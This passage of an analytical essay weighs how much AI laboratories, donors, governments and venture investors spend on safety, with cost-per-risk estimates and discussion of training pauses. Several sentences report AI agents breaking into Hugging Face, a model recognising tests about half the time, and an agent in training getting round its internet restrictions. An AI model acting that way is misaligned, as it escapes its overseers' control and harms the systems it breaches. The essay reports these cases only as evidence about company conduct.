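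Anthropic's case is weakest on whether its safety research outweighs the effect of another well-funded competitor speeding up AI development. The company released a more powerful model ten days after Amodei's September call to slow down. Readers can't judge the balance from the prospectus without a figure for safety spending, and even that would show only how much Anthropic spent, not what the research achieved.

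In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, columnist Michael Hiltzik doubts that Anthropic will keep its promises. He counts 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" and points to the disclaimer that Anthropic cannot assure investors that it will achieve that purpose. He compares the purpose to Google's motto "Don't be evil", which did not keep Google from paying a $22.5 million penalty in a privacy case. He argues that public shareholders can do nothing if the founders fail.

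Hiltzik also worries about roughly $500 billion in computing contracts that Anthropic mostly cannot cancel. His concern is financial, but the contracts also affect safety because they make a pause expensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI subsidiary about $3.1 billion a month under one of them. Leaving that computing capacity idle for six weeks would waste about $4.3 billion, though the company could reduce the waste by using the capacity for customers or safety research.

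Unlike the journalists who found the warnings startling, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger. In his view, it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats getting AI to act as intended as a mostly ordinary problem, because it wants to look as much like a normal company as possible. He also thinks it plays down how much it would give up for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

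His view is compatible with the filing's 93 pages of risk factors. Lawyers want a long list in case shareholders sue, while the people selling the shares want the risks to sound unlikely. If he is right that the company would give up more for safety than it admits, shareholders may face larger costs than the filing led them to expect. The delay announced eleven days after the listing is slight evidence for his view.

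## What laboratories, governments, donors and venture investors spend

Anthropic gave investors no figure for its safety spending, so outsiders have to estimate it from other information the company has published. Donors and governments disclose more, but they don't all define safety the same way.

### Laboratories

Anthropic devoted 6% of its research computing power to safety in one week of July 2026, which is the best recent figure for a laboratory. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share was about 12% for the part of that research driven by AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what the company counts as safety.

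Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, the L.A. Times reported, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* calculates that at least 62% of its computing budget that year went on something other than serving paying customers. If that 62% was all research, and the 6% share for July also held in 2025, safety research used about $270 million of computing power, or 2% of Anthropic's operating expenses. The same rough method gives about $390 million for the first half of 2026.

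The real sums could be well above or below these. Anthropic's 6% relies on best-effort labels, and the company plans its computing power as one pool without assessing each use separately. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a large model, so the 6% probably understates the effort spent on safety. If a safety researcher used half as much computing power as a capabilities researcher, 6% of the computing power would correspond to about 11% of the researchers.

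At the 2026 rate, Anthropic spends nearly $800 million a year on computing power for safety. The company is worth $1.5 trillion, so its shareholders break even on that spending if it lowers their yearly chance of losing everything by about 0.05 percentage points. Spending on this scale therefore doesn't show that Anthropic values preventing harm to outsiders, though the company may well value it.

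### Two earlier targets

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that, over the next four years, it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to align AI systems more capable than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, as *A genealogy of AI safety* recounts. The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it referred to a fixed amount of computing power while OpenAI's total was growing. If OpenAI had kept that amount running for safety throughout and its total capacity had doubled every year, safety would have received about 5% of the total over the four years.

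In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that. The comparison is loose because a budget includes salaries and "ethical use" covers more than Anthropic's label. Still, these differences are unlikely to close the gap. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no minimum for safety research.

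More recent proposals limit capability research instead of setting a target for safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies publish independently audited figures on how they use their computing power, and move much of it from capability research to serving customers and safety. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, though they don't expect that to be enough on its own.

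Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies evade a cap of this kind by relabelling their work. That broad definition is sensible for a cap, but it would produce a lower figure for safety than a company's own count.

### Donors and governments

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main philanthropic funders. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $550 million, and its forecasts for 2026 to about $1.8 billion:

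| | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient Giving** | $400 million | $1 billion |
| **Longview Philanthropy** | $60 million | $350 million |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | None | $250 million |
| **Macroscopic** | $30 million | $100 million |
| **Survival and Flourishing Fund** | $35 million | $30 million |

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It provided almost three-quarters of the 2025 total, so the field depends heavily on one couple's views about which risks matter.

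Many of these numbers are guesses. The $350 million for Longview, for instance, is twice the amount by which a total on its website grew in the first half of the year. The $400 million for Coefficient covers only the grants it publishes. Some money also appears twice, because one funder gives to another, which then makes its own grants.

The funders also take a broad view of safety. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. Anthropic's 6% of computing power would not include work such as campaigning for a new law.

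*A genealogy of AI safety* lists government funding of $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million for the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million from Australia. The total, about $309 million, accumulated over several years up to June 2026. The dataset includes large public programmes such as the UK's under "field-building", alongside fellowships and regranting funds, even though the UK institute also tests models.

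The same source's claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 looks doubtful because the dataset, to avoid double counting, includes only itemised grants and leaves out donors' annual totals. It records about $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, but according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient alone gave more than that in 2025.

### Why the totals differ so widely

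Impatient_Longtermist's 2025 *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) put global AI safety spending for 2024 at just over $100 million. Donors alone gave more than five times as much in 2025. Some of the difference is growth, since Longview more than doubled its giving that year, but a total of $100 million can hardly include the laboratories' own research.

A count of grants can miss much of the spending on a field such as interpretability. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, but estimates that the number of papers on it rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Much of the money for those papers probably came from AI companies, universities and investors.

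A single ambiguous grant can also change a spending total substantially. Open Philanthropy's giving for technical safety rose from $6.56 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, mostly because of one $30 million grant for general support of OpenAI. People still dispute whether that grant improved safety or helped start an AI race.

Even a company with perfect records can report different shares for safety, depending on what it counts as safety and which total it uses. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 4% for other research such as safety, 4% for filters that screen what the model receives and produces, and most of the rest for customers. The company could truthfully say that safety gets 4% of its total computing power, 6% of its research computing power, or 8% of the total if it counts the filters as safety.

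Adding together the figures for laboratories, governments, donors and investors would be a mistake. Some money would be counted twice, a start-up that raises $30 million this year may spend it over three years, and a government may announce the same programme more than once. A precise total hardly matters for the comparison with Jones's models, however, because his budget, at 1% of US GDP, would be about 170 times the $1.8 billion that donors expect to give in 2026.

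### Pauses and delays as evidence

A company's decisions may be better evidence of how much it values safety than its budget. A company that pauses for safety must expect to gain at least as much as the pause costs, so in principle that cost is a lower bound on the value of safety to the company. If the company refuses to pause, it must expect to gain less than the cost, which is then an upper bound.

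In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, calls the hold expensive and admirable. But she also reports that outside testers then told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. About half the time, the model recognized that it was being tested.

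Later in September an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. OpenAI suspended training and many other uses of its most capable models, and shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in safety tests. A few weeks earlier, the company had judged another doubtful model worth releasing.

Estimating the cost of such a delay requires knowing what would have happened without it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, for example, was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If new models caused all this growth and a two-week delay would have set it back by two weeks, revenue for the quarter would have been about 5.6% lower, a loss of some $930 million. The company would have lost far less if customers had waited two weeks and then bought just as much.

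At Anthropic's adjusted operating margin that quarter, 11%, losing $930 million in revenue would reduce profit by only about $100 million. But most of its computing contracts are fixed, so its costs wouldn't fall in proportion to its sales and the true loss would be larger. A two-week delay at a company of this size might therefore cost anywhere from very little to nearly a billion dollars.

Even better accounts wouldn't show how much a company spent on public safety by pausing, because a pause also protects the company from lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. If a pause costs $500 million and the company expects it to save $300 million in legal costs and $250 million in lost customers, it expects to gain $50 million by pausing, even if it cares nothing for anyone else. OpenAI made its decisions just after a well-publicised break-in, when all these motives were strong, and nobody outside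 the company can separate them. The lower bound therefore applies to the value of everything the pause achieved for OpenAI, and public safety may be a small part of that.

Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and it reassigned engineers. Moving staff costs at least their salaries. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at over $6.6 million per employee for the year to September, so moving a hypothetical 100 people for three months would cost about $165 million if revenue fell in proportion. Revenue would fall by less than that because existing customers keep paying, so the true cost probably lies between the staff's salaries and $165 million.

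Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest statement of what a company won't give up for safety. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had made a similar allowance in 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

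A critic can read Anthropic's change as putting market position ahead of safety. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a pause by a company that isn't ahead does little good, since its rivals reach the same capabilities anyway. Anthropic would act the same way under either reading, so its behaviour can't easily show which is right. It postponed its next large training run in November, when, in Mowshowitz's recent judgement, it had the best model on the market. The delay fits the new policy but is weak evidence of what the company would do if a rival were ahead.

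### What a donor gets for $100 million

A donor who wants to reduce existential risk has no revenue to measure. The natural yardstick is the cost of each unit of risk removed:

Cost per percentage point = size of the grant / reduction in risk, in percentage points

Suppose a $100 million programme lowers existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 80,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each. That is a quarter of the roughly $5,000 that some health charities spend to save a life. If the true reduction is ten times smaller, each life costs $12,500, and a donor would save more lives by giving to the health charity, unless they also count future generations.

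The measure is only as accurate as the estimate of the reduction in risk, which donors have to model because they can't observe it.

Gan's model of computing power can serve as an example, although it was not designed for donors and contains no prices. In the model, if safety's share of computing power rises from 5% to about 15%, taken from customers' share, and stays there for the 18-month takeoff, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%.

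Suppose the laboratory's computing costs start at $5.56 billion a quarter, as Anthropic's were in the second quarter of 2026, and double every six months. Over 18 months it would spend about $112 billion on computing, and the extra computing power for safety would cost about $11 billion. At roughly $0.6 billion per percentage point, safety research would be extremely good value.

But the result depends on Gan's assumption about how productive safety research is. If it were a tenth as productive and the starting risk stayed at 75%, the same spending would lower the risk by only about 1.7 points. Other published assumptions give much higher costs:

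| Assumptions | Spending | Fall in risk, percentage points | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gan, with Anthropic's costs** | $11 billion | 17 | $0.6 billion |
| **The same, with research a tenth as productive** | $11 billion | 1.7 | $6.5 billion |
| **The $100 million programme above** | $100 million | 0.001 | $100 billion |
| **Shulman and Thornley's cautious case** | $400 billion | 0.1 | $4 trillion |
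| **Jones's baseline** | One year's US GDP, about $31 trillion | 0.25 | $124 trillion |

The risks in the table differ. Shulman and Thornley include pandemics and nuclear war, and Jones considers spending so large that cheap opportunities would have run out long ago. Much of the gap between Gan and Jones comes from the starting risk, which is 75% in one case and 1% in the other. Even so, the highest cost is about 200,000 times the lowest, and no experiment has narrowed the range.

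Donors expect to give $1.8 billion in 2026. To save lives as cheaply as the health charities do, that money would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.0045 percentage points. At the first row's price it would lower the risk by more than 600 times that amount, and at Jones's price by about 1/300 of it. Donors who keep giving are implicitly assuming that the upper rows are closer to the truth, or are counting the value of people not yet born.

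### Safety as a business

Some safety work can pay for itself, and companies now do it as well as charities and institutes. Goodfire works on interpretability, and Gray Swan and Virtue AI work on security and evaluation. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* says investors put about $369 million into 20 deals in 2024, $626 million into 25 deals in 2025, and $439 million in part of 2026. New Market Pitch sells market research on the sector, which gives it a reason to define the sector broadly. *A genealogy of AI safety* records only about $268 million of venture investment.

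On the higher count, venture investors put in more than the listed donors gave in 2025. But the investors expect a profit, so they will fund different work from the donors.

Ralston hopes that AI safety will follow cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry. His fund has backed Chimera Cybersecurity, which defends small businesses against attacks; Lucid Computing, whose technology proves where AI computing takes place; and the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents. These companies have identifiable customers with a reason to pay, such as small businesses that want to avoid ransom demands.

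Supporters of commercial safety work also argue that relying on revenue pushes organizations to do useful work more than relying on grants does. A company that sells a poor product hears from its customers within weeks, while a charity can spend a year on research that impresses its funders before anyone finds out whether it is useful. Revenue from many customers may also be steadier than money from a few donors. The FTX Future Fund, for example, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in 2022 before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed, and some recipients had to return their grants.

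This is a good argument when customers can see a product fail, but they are poor judges of protection against rare events. Suppose a company sells a test for hidden goals in AI models, and the test is worthless and passes every model. Its customers will probably be pleased, because they wanted a pass and no disaster has happened yet. A competitor with a better test would fail some models and might lose business, so the company with the worthless test could earn more revenue.

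Critics worry more generally that buyers pay for features they can see. A filter that blocks insults works well in a sales demonstration, unlike a method for supervising systems more capable than people, which perhaps half a dozen laboratories in the world could use. A start-up under pressure from investors will tend to move towards products like the filter through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable to its founders at the time.

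Besides existential threats, Ralston lists other dangers that profit alone is unlikely to solve, including surveillance that entrenches authoritarian governments and the social breakdown that could follow if people no longer agreed on what is real. It is not obvious who would pay to prevent any of these. A government could create demand, for example by requiring independent tests before release, but it would also need to stop developers from choosing the most lenient tester.

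### Do responsible companies earn more?

Consultancies often report that careful companies do better financially. In 2025 EY surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Executives whose companies monitored AI in real time and had a committee to oversee it were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings.

EY sells advice on responsible AI, so it benefits from this conclusion. The executives were also describing their own companies, and someone who approved an oversight committee may be inclined to think it was worth the money. Even with an independent sponsor and audited accounts, the survey wouldn't show that the committees caused the growth.

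Suppose that half of 100 companies are well managed and that oversight committees have no effect on growth. Of the 50 well-managed companies, 40 have a committee, and 60% grow quickly with or without one. Of the 50 badly managed companies, 10 have a committee, and 30% grow quickly, again with or without one.

| | Companies | Growing quickly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a committee** | 50 | 27 | 54% |
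| **Without a committee** | 50 | 18 | 36% |

The companies with a committee are 50% more likely to grow quickly, even though the committees had no effect. This gap is larger than the one EY found for revenue. Growth could also lead companies to set up committees, since a company that is already growing can more easily afford one.

A company could run a better test on itself by introducing monitoring in half of its business units, chosen at random, and comparing their accidents, costs and sales with those of the other half a year later. This would measure the private return on preventing everyday errors reasonably well, but not the return on preventing a catastrophe, because in a typical year neither half would have one.
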